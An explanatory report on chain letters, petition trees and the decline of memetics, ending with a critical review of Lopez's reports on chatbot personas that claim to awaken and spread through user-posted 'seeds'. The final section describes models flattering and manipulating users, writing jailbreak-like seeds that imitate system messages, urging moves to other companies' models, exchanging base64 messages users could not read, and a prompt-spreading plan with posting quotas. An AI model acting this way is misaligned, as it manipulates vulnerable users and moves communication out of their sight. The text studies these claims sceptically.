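In *Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), David Morrison, who writes a blog about phylogenetic networks, doubts that the diagram is a family tree. He points out that Bennett and colleagues never defined any characters, which are features with a limited number of forms. For example, a letter's place of origin may be "the Netherlands" or "New England". Only shared changes are evidence of close descent. Letters that read "New England" may form their own branch, but letters that still read "the Netherlands" have only kept the original wording. A compression score combines similarity from shared changes with similarity from unchanged wording, and it cannot separate the two without a model of how letters change.

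Neighbour joining partly solves this problem, because it can pair letters correctly even when some, like P and Q, look alike only because they have changed little. But the method requires distances that add up along the branches, and nobody has shown how a letter's compressed size grows each time someone retypes it.

A better reply is that the tree agrees with features people can see for themselves. The lecture slides define a perfect phylogeny as one in which, for every character, or feature, the items with the same form occupy a single connected part of the tree, so each new form need have arisen only once. Bennett and colleagues call their tree almost perfect by this standard, since St. Jude, the $470,000 and the "51 days" each occur in one group. In effect, they did check the tree against features, but the check is not blind, because they chose the features after the tree was finished,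 and the features were part of the text that the program had compressed. The car story is a whole passage and must have affected the scores considerably, but "St. Jude" is a few characters out of 2,000 and can hardly have affected them.

Bennett and colleagues also applied the compression method to the complete mitochondrial DNA of 18 mammals. Traditional methods, applied to one mitochondrial gene at a time, place primates closest to rodents for about half a dozen genes and closest to the group that includes cows, horses, whales and cats for about as many. The compression method gave the second answer, which fossils and other genes also support.

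Morrison's second objection is to drawing the relationships as a tree. He put the same scores into NeighborNet, a program that draws a network instead of forcing the data into a tree. Where the data support two different groupings, the network has a box instead of a single line. The resulting network had long separate ends, a tangled middle and a few fairly clear groups, and he could not place L2, L13, L23 or L31 with any confidence.

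The long ends do not count against a tree, because each letter's own errors lengthen its twig without changing where the twig joins the branch. The tangled middle is a more serious problem. It could come from mixed letters like L28, from typists who made the same change independently, or from noise in the scores, and the network does not show which. The larger groups are probably real, because both diagrams contain groups and the features fit them, but the order of the smaller branches is uncertain. Researchers could test this on a larger set, such as the more than 170 luck letters of this type that VanArsdale's *The Paper Chain Letter Archive* offers for testing methods of reconstructing descent.

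### Petitions that record their own route

Luck letters usually don't show who passed them on. In some email petitions, each signer added a name to the bottom of a list before forwarding the message, so every copy lists the signers it passed through, in order from the first.

In *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008) studied a petition against the war in Iraq that circulated in 2002 and 2003. They searched the web for copies that people had posted to mailing lists and found 637 copies with different lists, containing nearly 20,000 names in all. If each person signs only once, the lists fit together into a tree in which a signer's parent is the person named directly above them.

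The lists did not match perfectly because people had replaced some names with those of politicians, repeated or dropped blocks of names, and in one case mixed the ends of two lists. The researchers linked any two names that stood next to each other in at least one copy, which gave 19,784 links among 19,302 names. A tree with that many names has 19,301 links, so they had to remove 483. They decided which to keep with an algorithm that favoured links found in many copies. After some trimming, the tree had 18,119 signers.

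The petition's tree was unexpectedly long and narrow. The median signer was 288 steps from the start, there were never more than 82 signers at the same distance, and 94 per cent of signers had exactly one child. If everyone who takes part forwards a petition to all their friends, it should reach many people in a few steps. When Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg simulated this on a network of 4.4 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal, half the signers were within five steps of the start.

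They suggested two causes for the tree's shape. The first is that people answer email after very different delays, and the friends of one sender often know each other. If each friend waits a while, signs the longest list that has arrived and sends it to the others, their names end up one below another on a single list instead of on separate lists. The second is the group reply, which goes only to people who have already received the petition. The simulated trees resembled the real one when about 95 per cent of participants replied to the group instead of forwarding the petition to their own contacts.

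Golub and Jackson (2010) offered a simpler explanation, which needs neither delays nor group replies. They tried to reproduce part of the tree of an older petition in support of public radio, which Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg had also traced and which had a similar shape. In their model, each signer sends the petition to 30 new people, each of whom signs with a probability just under 1 in 30, so R is slightly below 1. Most such petitions die out quickly and unnoticed. By a standard approximation, about one in 60 would ever reach 2,442 signers, the size of the part they were trying to match. Researchers study only these rare survivors, and a petition that barely replaces itself at each step needs many steps to grow that large.

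The other half of their explanation is that researchers see only the routes that lead to a posted copy. Golub and Jackson had about 70 signers in each simulated tree post their copies, reconstructed the visible part and kept the results that were about the right size. The resulting 10,000 trees were close to the real ones in depth and width. Some signers in the full trees had as many as eight children, but in the visible part nearly all had one, because a branch stays hidden unless somebody further along it posts a copy. Golub and Jackson acknowledge that they chose their settings, including the 30 recipients, after a short search.

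In the Iraq petition's tree, 94.3 per cent of the 18,119 signers had exactly one child, and this follows almost entirely from the researchers having a few hundred very long lists. The tree had 557 ends, so it can have branched in at most 556 places. That leaves at least 17,006 signers, or 93.9 per cent, with exactly one child. Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell later proved a general version of this in *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*. If there is a limit to how many children any signer has, and very few signers post their copies, nearly everyone in the visible tree will have one child, whatever the full tree looks like.

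They also estimated how much of the Iraq tree is missing. Signers at the ends of the visible tree are there only because they posted a copy, so they can't be used to estimate how common posting was. Of the other 17,562 signers, 63 (0.36 per cent) had posted one. In all, 620 signers had posted copies, and if they are 0.36 per cent of the total, about 173,000 people signed, of whom the tree contains roughly a tenth.

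This estimate counts against the 2008 model, which best matched the real tree when 22 per cent of signers posted their copies. Delays and group replies may still have played a part, but the tree's shape is not good evidence for them, since a model without either produces much the same shape.

### Descent, selection and the data they require

A program will draw a tree for any set of files, related or not, so the tree alone is not evidence of shared descent. Even a high similarity score can mislead. Bennett and colleagues also used their measure to look for plagiarism, and it flagged two programming assignments as unusually alike. After the two students were promised immunity, they said they had discussed the problem but had not worked on it together. If they were telling the truth, the similarity came from their discussion and not from copying. Shared descent is a much safer conclusion for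 letters that have the same wrong number, the same saint and the same sum of money.

Selection is harder to establish, because a branch can also grow large by luck. In Golub and Jackson's model, every signer is equally likely to pass the petition on, yet a few petitions reach thousands of people and the rest disappear. A tree also cannot separate the effects of features that appeared together, such as the car story and the 51 days. The evidence for selection would be stronger if a feature arose separately on several branches and the letters carrying it left more descendants each time than the nearest branch without it. The car story arose only once among the 33 letters.

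Any study of this kind, whether of luck letters or of the prompts that chatbot users post, needs four things:

1. Dated copies, to place the root and to measure how fast each branch grew. VanArsdale asks contributors for the date and place of each letter, and Bennett and colleagues urge them to include the envelope and postmark.
2. Readable variants, with the full text of each and its mistakes left in. If every copy is identical there is nothing to compare, and if people reword the text completely each time, little remains to link one copy to another.
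3. Errors that copies share only through descent. "Beleiving", which appears in L4, is poor evidence because many people misspell the word that way. "Yenezuela", in Sonia John's letter, is better, though two typists could misread the same faded V. Several odd features that always occur together are better still.
4. A record of how the researchers found the copies. Bennett's letters are the ones that happened to reach him, and the Iraq petition is visible only through the few hundred people who posted it.

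## Why memetics was largely abandoned

A luck letter is a definite text, so researchers can date its copies and trace a mistake from one to the next. Memetics applied the idea of evolution by copying to all of culture, including pottery, science and religion, where such evidence is much harder to get. Popular books on memes drew wide attention in the 1990s, but in *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, Chvaja (2020) could name only two well-known scholars who still worked as memeticists, Susan Blackmore and Daniel Dennett.

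### What the memeticists claimed

Most of Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* argues that natural selection favours genes that get copied, whatever the effect on the group or the species. In one chapter, on memes, Dawkins used culture to show that the argument would hold for anything copied with variation, not only DNA. Chvaja regards the chapter as a teaching aid. He follows Jeremy Burman, who traces the idea's fame to a 1982 collection in which Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted it as a contribution to the study of the mind.

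Dawkins took the idea further in his essay "Viruses of the Mind" (1993), a year before his article on the St Jude letter. He argued that ideas that include an instruction to pass them on, as evangelical religions do, can spread like infections even if they harm the people who hold them.

Dennett treats natural selection as a general procedure that produces good design without a designer wherever copying, variation and selection occur together. He also thinks the memes a brain takes in reorganise it so thoroughly that they help make it a person.

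Blackmore makes the largest claim, that human ancestors became able to imitate one another accurately enough for skills and sounds to count as replicators. The earliest memes, perhaps ways of lighting fires or preparing food, helped people survive. Later ones spread because people were inclined to copy them, whether or not this helped anyone have more children. Good imitators then had an advantage, which favoured genes for bigger brains. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, she calls language, music and technology parasites that evolved for their own sake, though many became useful to their hosts.

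"For their own sake" means that memes come to have whatever features get them copied. This differs from the ordinary view of culture only when those features harm people, or at least do them no good. If a recipe spreads because it is cheap and tasty, saying that the recipe benefits too adds nothing. But a letter that spreads by frightening people makes them worry and pay for postage, so the claim has some content in that case.

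### A journal and three challenges

The online *Journal of Memetics* began in 1997. In *The Origin and Evolution of Culture and Creativity*, published in the first volume, Gabora (1997) argued that memes, unlike genes, come without instructions for copying them, so our brains copy them, and do so strategically. The journal published 41 original articles, about five a year, before it closed in 2005. Memetics was rare elsewhere too. According to Chvaja, a search of the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, found only 41 articles from 1986 to 2004 that used the word "memetics".

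Bruce Edmonds, one of the journal's editors, warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002) that academics would look elsewhere if memetics remained only a way of thinking about culture, and he set memeticists three tasks.

1. **A conclusive case study.** Researchers should find one cultural process in which people copy something physical, accurately and many times over. The lines of descent must last long enough for adaptation to occur. Over a long period, success must follow from identifiable features, and the numbers must fit population genetics, including the Price equation.
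2. **A theory of when a memetic model helps.** Edmonds might tell a friend that the 192 bus goes from Stockport to central Manchester. The friend is unlikely to rely on a long chain of such reports, because anyone can check the timetable, and the information is valuable because it is true. A nursery rhyme may instead survive because it is easy to remember, since almost any rhythmic words would get a child to sleep. Memeticists needed a testable rule for telling such cases apart.
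3. **A simulation in which copying emerges.** The programmer must not build imitation in. It has to arise among simulated people whose behaviour would seem believable to outsiders, such as biologists, and must then turn into an evolutionary process.

For the case study, Edmonds suggested nursery rhymes, which children learn by rote, or legal phrases, which lawyers repeat exactly so that courts have no chance to reinterpret them. Luck letters come close to what he wanted, but he required more than a plausible link between a meme's features and its success, and VanArsdale's reasons why particular wordings spread are only plausible.

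The journal closed because it received too few good submissions, and Edmonds wrote a short assessment of memetics for its last issue. The blog post *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) quotes it at length. Edmonds distinguished a broad approach, which uses evolutionary models to study how people communicate, from a narrow one, which relies on a close analogy between memes and genes. He thought only the narrow approach had failed, and work on the broad one continued under other names. He wrote that memeticists had mostly redescribed familiar things in new words, and had tried to explain religion and consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models.

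### Five weaknesses

Nobody could agree on how much of a culture makes one meme. The anthropologist Maurice Bloch used the example of what a farmer knows about the weather, arguing that any count of the separate pieces in this knowledge is arbitrary. Times Higher Education's *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*, a review of the collection that includes his argument, calls his critique "quite devastating". Dennett defined a meme as the smallest element that people copy reliably and often. The first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony fit this definition, but Blackmore sees no problem with counting the whole symphony as a meme too.

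Genes, like memes, have no fixed length, so varying in size was not the problem with memes. A textbook passage in LSE's *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* defines a gene as a length of chromosome that lasts long enough for selection to change how common it is. Recombination, the reshuffling of DNA between generations, breaks up longer stretches. The problem with memes was that nobody had a way to find out which parts of the farmer's knowledge stay together, as biologists can for stretches of DNA and readers can for passages in luck letters.

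Memeticists also disagreed about where memes are. When someone tells a joke and a friend repeats it, the meme could be the exact words, the gist or something in the two people's memories. Juan Delius and Robert Aunger placed memes in the brain, while William Benzon and Derek Gatherer placed them outside it, in pots, songs and written words. A pot is therefore an effect of a meme on the first view and a meme itself on the second. According to Aunger's *Introduction* to *Darwinizing Culture*, the collection that includes Bloch's critique, Gatherer preferred objects and behaviour because researchers can count them but cannot observe mental states. However, counting pots does not show how many people know how to make one.

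Aaron Lynch's definition has a similar problem. He held that the memory of an earthquake is a meme if it comes from a news report, but not if it comes from feeling the earthquake. Even when two people remember the same fact, a researcher would therefore need to know how each learned it before counting the memes. In 1976, Dawkins himself did not distinguish between memes and the things that carry them, but in 1982 he placed memes in the brain.

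Memeticists' explanations of why a meme succeeded were often circular. They might say that a tune is everywhere because it is a fit meme, when the only evidence of its fitness is that it is everywhere. Aunger notes that critics accused memeticists of this. Richard Brodie's *Virus of the Mind* proposed that memes succeed by pushing four "buttons": anger, fear, hunger and lust. This is an improvement because it names causes, but almost any popular story can be said afterwards to have pushed at least one button. To avoid circularity, researchers have to measure the feature thought to make a meme succeed separately from how widely the meme spreads.

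Memeticists also had little to say about why people choose to pass things on. The 2015 blog post describes a storytelling session among the Winnebago, a Native American people. Everyone present has heard the story before, but the group has authorised only certain people to tell it, and most listeners could not tell it well. The teller changes the wording each time and responds to the audience's pleasure or disapproval. A listener may love the story and remember it perfectly but never pass it on, for reasons unrelated to the story's features.

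Finally, memetic explanations seldom predicted anything that rival theories did not. Boyd and Richerson, two critics of memetics, describe how instruments such as the compass improved by small steps. Aunger, in the *Conclusion* to the collection, points out that people may have kept the tools that best met their needs, or memes may have gained copies by becoming more useful to people. Both explanations predict the same improvement. Shared beliefs could also come from genes or similar experiences instead of copying, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people often rebuild an idea from what they already know.

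### Testing a hypothesis on urban legends

Some researchers did test an idea taken from Dawkins. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) asked whether urban legends spread partly because they arouse emotions most people share, and not only because they seem true or useful. They studied disgust because psychologists had already listed its causes, such as contact with bodily fluids or eating something contaminated.

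In the first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends, with at least eight students rating each one. The researchers had chosen 76 of the legends for their disgusting content. Students said they would be more willing to pass on legends they found more disgusting, but this effect appeared only after the researchers controlled for other factors, such as plausibility. Because a disgusting legend might be popular for some other reason, a second study varied the disgust directly.

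The researchers randomly chose 12 of the disgusting legends and wrote three versions of each, varying in disgust. In the medium version of one legend, a man drinks from a soda bottle and finds a dead rat at the bottom. In the mildest version he notices the smell and does not drink, and in the strongest he also swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at one level of disgust. On a seven-point scale, students' willingness to pass a story on was 0.71 points higher for the strongest versions than for the mildest. The medium versions scored only 0.07 points higher than the mildest, a difference that chance could easily produce. The strongest version scored higher than the mildest in ten of the 12 stories, even though students found the strongest versions the least plausible.

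Both studies relied on what students said they would do. In the third, the researchers counted how many of seven kinds of disgusting content each of the 76 legends contained, and looked for the legends on ten websites about such stories. In one legend, a woman eating fried chicken discovers that it is a rat, which counts as both contact with an animal and eating something unsuitable. With each additional kind of disgusting content, a legend's chance of appearing on one more site rose by about 20 per cent. This is only a rough guide to how far a legend has spread, because the legends were chosen by website editors rather than by the people who pass them on.

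These studies avoid the circular argument because the researchers measured disgust independently of popularity. Heath and colleagues say they did not examine why people pass the stories on, which leaves the other gap open. They suggest that people may enjoy the emotion or feel closer to those who share it.

Shared human emotions are enough to explain the results, so the results do not support the stronger claim that legends evolve for their own benefit. Other researchers have used the finding without treating legends as replicators. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) list it as "emotional bias", one of several tendencies to remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others.

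### Why a rival programme grew

Chvaja compares memetics with gene-culture coevolution. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published their first model of it in 1976, the year *The Selfish Gene* came out. They treated culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes and asked when individuals benefit from learning from others. Their approach did not require culture to come in separate units or people to copy accurately.

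They used their models to predict that natural selection would favour people who copy the most common behaviour in their group or the behaviour of the most successful individuals. If people copied others at random, useful habits would rarely become established. In a laboratory experiment published in 2008, Richard McElreath and colleagues found both tendencies. Participants imitated more successful people when they knew who those were, and the more common choice when everyone had done equally well.

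The theory also makes predictions about genes. Most people lose the ability to digest the sugar in milk at around age five. Where people kept cattle, adults who could still digest it had more food, so the gene variant responsible should be most common where cattle farming began earliest, and it is. Joseph Henrich, who built on the early models, has written about this case. Researchers can test the prediction about milk without defining a unit of cattle farming or finding where it sits in the brain.

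Chvaja attributes the different course of memetics to its origins. Biologists knew the patterns of heredity from Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, and had a theory of natural selection, long before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Dawkins worked in the opposite direction, starting with the gene, generalising it to replicators of any kind and proposing the meme as another example. Memeticists accepted that evolution needs replicators, so they had to look for a cultural equivalent of DNA. Many spent their time on what memes are instead of testing hypotheses about culture.

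Memeticists separated the success of memes from the reproductive success of people. If a practice can spread whether or not it helps anyone survive, the theory gives no reason to expect it in one environment more than another. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich usually assumed that culture helps people survive and reproduce, so they could predict how practices would vary with conditions. This attracted anthropologists and psychologists who had data to test those predictions.

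Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists accept it and work with it, so he explains why memetics lost support without claiming to settle whether it was wrong. He compares only two programmes, so he cannot separate the effect of their origins from the effects of other differences. For example, he notes that memeticists often published their ideas in popular books without peer review.

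### Tyler's and Blackmore's replies

In 2005, Edmonds called memetics "a short-lived fad" and supported this with a graph of how often papers in Google Scholar mentioned it. Mentions appeared to peak in 2001 and then fall steeply. Tim Tyler, who later wrote a book on memetics, repeated the search in November 2008 and found that the number had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He suggested that Google Scholar takes time to add recent papers, so counts for the latest years always look low.

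Tyler's explanation is convincing, and the graph is not good evidence of decline. But critics of memetics also mention the field, and an increase in mentions does not address Edmonds's main complaint, the lack of results. The Web of Science count is less affected by this error because it covers 19 years, and a delay in adding papers would mainly affect the last one or two.

In *Memetics Criticisms*, Tyler accepts that memetics "has never taken off" but argues that gene-culture coevolution is essentially the same theory without the word "meme". He blames social scientists for being slow to accept Darwinian explanations of culture. Some critics object that people design culture on purpose. Tyler replies that intentional changes are one source of variation, and that products still compete afterwards, as the video formats VHS and Betamax did.

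*Why is there still no science of memes?*, a lecture abstract by Blackmore (2005), raised the possibilities that memetics might be wrong, might be continuing under other names or might frighten people. Blackmore remained optimistic. She answers the disputes over the units and location of memes by defining a meme as whatever people imitate, so printed texts and dance steps both count. She also points out that Darwin explained natural selection without a concept of the gene. Aunger rejects the comparison because genes already account for much of what people inherit, so anyone who proposes a second kind of replicator has to show that it exists and how it copies.

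If Tyler is right that the two theories are the same, little of memetics remains to defend except the name. Blackmore acknowledged this in a 2019 report on a meeting about memetics, which Chvaja quotes: "If they are the same, I might as well give up on memetics!" She also asked whether any testable prediction would distinguish the two.

Blackmore argues that memetics differs from gene-culture theory in who benefits when a practice spreads. She cites the witch persecutions, which kept spreading although they killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people and caused enormous suffering. It is hard to see how they benefited people or their genes. But Chvaja points out that gene-culture theorists also allow for harmful practices. The persecutions could decide between the theories only if one theory predicted where, or for how long, they would spread and the other did not.

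### Five questions for claims that something spreads for its own sake

The weaknesses of memetics suggest five questions to ask of any such claim. Luck letters are an example where only some of these questions have been answered yet.

1. **What exactly do people copy?** With luck letters it is a text, or a passage such as the car story that stays together from copy to copy.
2. **Where is it, and how can researchers count it?** The letters are on paper. Researchers can count those that survive, though not the readers who remember them.
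3. **Which feature helps it to spread, and can anyone measure that feature without counting copies?** A deadline is visible in the text, but whether it causes more copying needs a separate test.
4. **Who passes it on, and why?** For luck letters the evidence on this is thin.
5. **What does the claim predict that a simpler explanation does not?** People may send the letter because 20 photocopies are a cheap precaution against bad luck. This would explain much of what the letters' history shows, without supposing that they spread for their own sake.

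## How chatbot personas are reported to spread, step by step

Memeticists seldom had a text they could follow from one person to the next. Chatbot personas may be easier to trace, because users post seeds in public. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez thinks the cycle begins when a user chats with ChatGPT for a long time, or pastes in a seed, and a character appears that claims to have woken up. The user introduces it on Reddit and starts posting what it writes. Some users then publish seeds and spores or set up forums for them, where a stranger may find a seed and paste it into a new chat.

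The model writes most of the text in this cycle, and people paste and post it. Lopez often describes the persona as in charge, but she has much weaker evidence for that than for the existence of the posts.

### The first chat

Lopez learned about most "awakenings" from users' later accounts on Reddit, which often said the process took a few days. She found only a few transcripts of the chats themselves, and in those the user had often started with a seed. Yet in *Parasitic AI* (2026), written for the organisation CivAI, she says that personas usually appeared without one. Both may be true, since people who paste in a seed they found online are perhaps more willing to share the chat. But she has no transcript of an unprompted awakening, so her view that most were unprompted rests on users' memories and on her own trials with GPT-4o, which she mentions without details.

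She attributes the "vast majority" of cases to GPT-4o but gives no figure. The posts nearly always point to some form of ChatGPT, and she infers the exact model from circumstantial evidence. She also cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65 per cent of ChatGPT queries, so it would account for about two-thirds of cases even if all of ChatGPT's models were equally likely to produce such a persona. By "vast majority" she presumably means a larger share.

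In *How AI Manipulates*, posted in October 2025, Lopez goes through the only transcript she had found that starts at the beginning of the conversation. The conversation began on 1 July 2025 and ran to about 100,000 words over a few weeks. The user pasted in a seed of 24 words, and the model immediately answered as if from a deeper layer of itself. When he asked whether it knew anything about him, it made guesses that would fit many people, as fortune-tellers do, and then turned one of his childhood memories into a myth. Later it wrote new seeds for him. He used one on Microsoft's Copilot, filmed the result and promoted the project online.

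Readers disagreed about who was steering this conversation. One commenter thinks the model treated it as a role-playing game, and that it was slow to take on a character until the user asked it to guess things about him, then developed whatever he seemed to enjoy. Lopez finds this plausible as an explanation of how the character formed. But she thinks that once the user took the character seriously, the model kept playing it as a real being with aims, and that imitating aims in real life amounts to having them. The user's saved memories or earlier chats, which the transcript does not include, may also have shaped the replies. On either reading, the model wrote the new seeds, and the user tried them out and publicised them.

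### Posting as a pair

In Lopez's chronology, the user joins or returns to Reddit in about May and introduces the persona in a post. The post begins with a few lines by the user, followed by a long statement in the persona's voice about its awakening. From then on, the account is almost entirely about the AI, and most comments end with a joint signature of two names, a title and a row of symbols. Users call such a pair a "dyad", and many describe the relationship as a romance or a friendship.

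Lopez documents this step best, because the posts are public and dated. She shows many of them as screenshots, leaving out names to protect the people involved. She guesses that about 30 per cent of the accounts were new, so her observation that users dropped their previous interests can only apply to the rest.

Lopez judges from the style that the model wrote most of the text. By June and July, many comments seemed to contain nothing written by the person, and some forums had long exchanges between two personas. In these exchanges, each user copies the other's comment into a chat and posts the chatbot's reply. CivAI quotes one participant's joke, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". The comments tend to begin and end with elaborate formulas, and Lopez suspects that these are partly there to show the user which part of the reply to copy.

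One of these exchanges switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Lopez decoded it and presumes that the two users no longer knew what they were posting. That may be true, but either user could have decoded the text in seconds with a free tool or asked a chatbot what it meant.

### Seeds, spores and other projects

Next, according to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the persona "begins to orchestrate a project". Lopez calls this development very consistent, but her later count put the share of cases with a project at about 30 per cent, according to CivAI. That would be roughly 35 of the 115 cases she had recorded. She acknowledges that even this share may be too high, because people promoting something are easier to come across.

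The projects include seeds, spores, forums, long manifestos and campaigns for AI rights. Most seeds are a paragraph or two describing the character they are meant to call up, often inside invented computer code. They work a little like a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its usual rules. A commenter who analyzed the 24-word seed noted that it imitates a message from the system's own software, describes the model as more than an ordinary assistant and ends in mystical language. One pair also circulated seeds with explicit instructions for replacing the user's view of the world, the only such seeds Lopez had found.

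Spores are mostly for private use, and users share guides to making them. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, who had been absorbed in such a persona from April to late June, describes carrying transcripts from one model to another. Whole transcripts took up too much of the context window, so the user asked the model to condense itself into a short "sigil". The sigil reportedly brought back the same character in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, all made by other companies, though models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. The user came up with the idea of condensing the persona, but Lopez says the suggestion to move to another company's model often comes from the AI.

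The messages Lopez decoded from base64 also contained a plan for spreading a prompt. It set quotas of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two articles a week on the blogging site Medium. Recruits were to paste the prompt into several systems and report what happened. The plan is as direct a request for copies as any luck letter, but she does not report whether anyone followed it.

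The users' past posts suggest that they were not the sort of people to start such projects, so she thinks the personas are behind many of them. However, a chatbot also makes projects much easier. Someone who would never have written a manifesto or built a website can now have one in an afternoon, so more manifestos and websites would appear even if no model ever suggested them. More complete transcripts would help by showing who raised the idea first.

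### From one user's post to another user's chat

Seeds form a line of descent only if people who paste them also repost them, and the forums Lopez describes are poorly suited to this. Most have about ten subscribers and one person who posts, whose posts get at most one upvote. The largest had between 1,000 and 2,000 subscribers, most of whom she assumes were not part of a dyad. She noticed that users are absorbed in their own persona and rarely post about anyone else's.

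There are some signs that seeds pass between people. The users in the transcripts had often come across their seeds somewhere. Lopez traced the 24-word seed to a community around Robert Grant, who announced "The Architect" on 31 May 2025. This was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that somebody has set up with their own instructions and files. The seed appears to be part of a longer text that is supposed to make ordinary ChatGPT take on the same character. If so, the seed came from a character that a person designed. But Lopez says the user in the transcript may have written the seed himself and shared it with that community.

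After he promoted his chat online, he became convinced that other people had stolen his rituals and were getting better results. Lopez describes this as paranoia and does not identify any such people. The only new chat she can tie to one of his seeds is the one he started himself in Copilot.

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez never follows a seed from one user to a second who then posts a version for a third. One commenter wrote that, as far as they knew, the "virus" had not yet gone through one reproductive cycle. That claim may be too strong, since the transcript begins with a seed and leads to new ones.

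The number of personas also depends on how many arise without a seed. Suppose GPT-4o produces 100 a week without one, and each persona leads to an average of 0.2 more through the seeds its user posts. The total settles at 100/(1 − 0.2), or 125 a week, of which seeds account for 25. A change to the model could then raise the number of personas steeply, even with R for the seeds far below 1.

Many manifestos also state the aim of getting these ideas into the training data of future models. If that ever works, it will be slow. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, was unlikely to have learned from anything written after January of that year.

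### The ChatGPT updates of spring 2025

GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing that matched the whole pattern before January 2025. Some readers objected that parts of the pattern were older. One mentioned Sydney, the character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes played in 2023, whose conversations had ended up in training data with human help. Lopez replied that she meant the full sequence from awakening to project, and reworded the post.

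| Date in 2025 | What happened, according to Lopez |
|---|---|
| January to March | A trickle of cases |
| 27 March | OpenAI updates GPT-4o |
| Start of April | Awakenings suddenly become common |
| 10 April | ChatGPT starts to remember past chats |
| 28 April | The GPT-4o release that many people blame for its sycophancy |
| May | Users introduce their personas on Reddit |
| June | Users publish seeds, spores and manifestos |
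| June and July | Comments that the model wrote entirely reach their peak |

The later rows are ordered partly for storytelling. Lopez says the projects were more spread out over time than her account suggests, and that the length of each stage varied greatly between users.

Lopez considers the update of 27 March the main cause of the jump in cases. The two other candidates fit the timing less well. The popular explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, but the release that people blame came weeks after the jump, too late for an error of a few days in its date to matter. The new memory, which users credit, is a better candidate, but it also seems to have arrived slightly late. Lopez wonders whether OpenAI was already testing it on some users in March, though she doubts that the test would have been large enough.

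Her argument for it is based on timing. She does not say what the update changed or how it would produce awakenings. A commenter lists two earlier GPT-4o updates, on 20 November 2024 and 29 January 2025. If updates come about two months apart, a random date has roughly a one in twelve chance of falling within five days after one, so a coincidence is unlikely but quite possible.

The dates of the awakenings are also uncertain. Users often reported them later, and someone looking back from May may not remember whether something began on 1 April or 10 April. ChatGPT's memory feature could therefore have played a bigger part at the start than Lopez's chronology implies. Changes to ChatGPT also don't directly explain at least one case, that of a man who apparently used only DeepSeek, a Chinese company's chatbot, and whose experience also started at the beginning of April.

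OpenAI could probably settle much of this by checking its own records for how often GPT-4o claimed, on each day from January to April, to have awakened. Reddit posts only show when users chose to talk about these claims.

### How Lopez gathered her cases

Lopez spent most of a month's working time reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She used no AI to find or record cases because a model might distort the results. The original post includes no totals, but in the comments she says that she has recorded 115 cases and seen many more. She also admits that she is "not very good or organized" at this kind of data collection.

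She does not say how many of the accounts she read did not fit. She had also worked through about half of a directory of Reddit communities devoted to such personas. People who talk about spirals and awakening will be common there, however rare they are among ChatGPT users overall, so the sample cannot show how often a persona turns out this way.

Lopez estimates that between 2,000 and 10,000 people are affected in total, but she is not confident in this. ChatGPT had about 800 million users at the time, according to a figure she quotes, so her estimate would be between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 users. Another commenter pointed out that most people post little or nothing online. More than a million people could be affected if that is equally true of those with such a persona, but a few thousand is about right if the persona makes its user post much more. Lopez's sample contains only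 people who posted, so it can't show which is the case.

She also lists what seemed to be the strongest predictors of who is affected: heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. To her surprise, sexual or romantic role-play with chatbots did not seem to matter. These observations have no comparison group. Suppose 30 of 100 affected users mention cannabis. If 30 of every 100 similar Reddit users also mention it, cannabis predicts nothing, but if only 10 do, it may be important. A proper comparison group would be Reddit users of about the same age and activity who also talk to ChatGPT a lot. Even then, researchers would only be counting people who write publicly about their drug use or diagnoses.

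Lopez's informal trials of seeds on ChatGPT 5 have the same gap. About half worked, but she does not say how many she ran. If, for example, three out of six worked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. She also ran no control prompts, so mystical text that nobody wrote as a seed might have worked just as well.

Some readers ran their own rough tests. One gave OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 text from a website that strings together random New Age phrases, and both replied in the same mystical style. When the reader tried a word-by-word scramble of two occult books, no model replied that way. A text may therefore need some coherence to prompt this kind of reply, but it does not need to be a seed.

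A reader of *How AI Manipulates* tried the 24-word seed through OpenAI's API. GPT-4o mostly ignored it. A version of the model labelled "latest" responded like a therapist on the first attempt. On the second, with the randomness setting turned up, it produced a strange conversation that reminded the reader of hypnosis. Lopez ran the same seed on ChatGPT 5 with memory and custom instructions switched off. She got a similar character, but the model presented it more explicitly as a story.

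A better trial would test a seed, an ordinary spiritual text of the same length and a plain greeting on the same model, each in dozens of separate chats without memory. People who did not know which text had opened each chat would then judge the replies.

Lopez accepted some of these criticisms. When a commenter asked what supported her claim that most cases were clearly harmful, she said she had probably overstated it, and edited the post. Another reader asked for a table of anonymised users with dates, forums and features. She said she hoped to record her data more systematically.

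### Journalists, laboratories and other users

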